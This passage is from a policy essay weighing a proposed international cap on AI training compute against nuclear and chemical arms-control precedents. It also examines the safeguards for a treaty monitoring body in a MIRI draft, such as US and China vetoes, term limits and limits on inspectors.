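These objections apply more to a low cap than to a high one. A training run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days needs about 400 megawatts, and only a few companies could attempt it, so the comparison with nuclear facilities is reasonable. At 10^24 FLOP, Fudan's objections are largely right. A high cap is therefore easier to verify, but it permits models that may already be dangerous.

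A cap on computing power would also become outdated faster than a limit on nuclear missiles. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear missiles took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after nine years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took about 2 × 10^28 at the start. AI negotiators would have to finish much faster or let a technical body adjust the cap later.

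AI's commercial value may be the biggest obstacle to a cap on computing power. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members help with nuclear power in return for giving up weapons, which is possible because a country can have nuclear power without nuclear weapons. With AI, the same general-purpose model may be both profitable and dangerous. The ban on chemical weapons is a more encouraging precedent, because governments accepted inspections of private chemical companies, but those companies did not have to stop improving their main products.

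A treaty on superintelligence would also have to succeed more completely than the NPT has. The NPT has 191 parties and probably kept many countries from building nuclear weapons, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues think that building even one superintelligence outside the treaty would be comparable to a large nuclear war.

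### Who would control the monitors

A body would have great power if it knew where every large cluster was, read developers' code and decided which methods they could use. It could favour one country's companies or pass on developers' secrets. Governments could also use its records on researchers to persecute critics.

The MIRI draft includes several safeguards:

- The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions.
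- Its director would serve four-year terms, at most two, and the council could remove them earlier.
- Emergency changes to the caps would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them.
- Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away from a training site, and the site would log what they looked at.

Scher and colleagues also argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it. That is a good argument for accepting some monitoring if superintelligence is close. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks it is far off, because the monitoring would begin immediately.

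The vetoes protect the United States and China from each other, but they do little for anyone else. India or France would have no vote unless the council admitted them, and a researcher whose work the treaty banned would depend on their own country's courts. An independent appeals panel, published decisions and a vote for other regions would help. Requiring countries to renew the treaty every few years would also help, although a fixed expiry date could encourage them to prepare for a race when the treaty ended.
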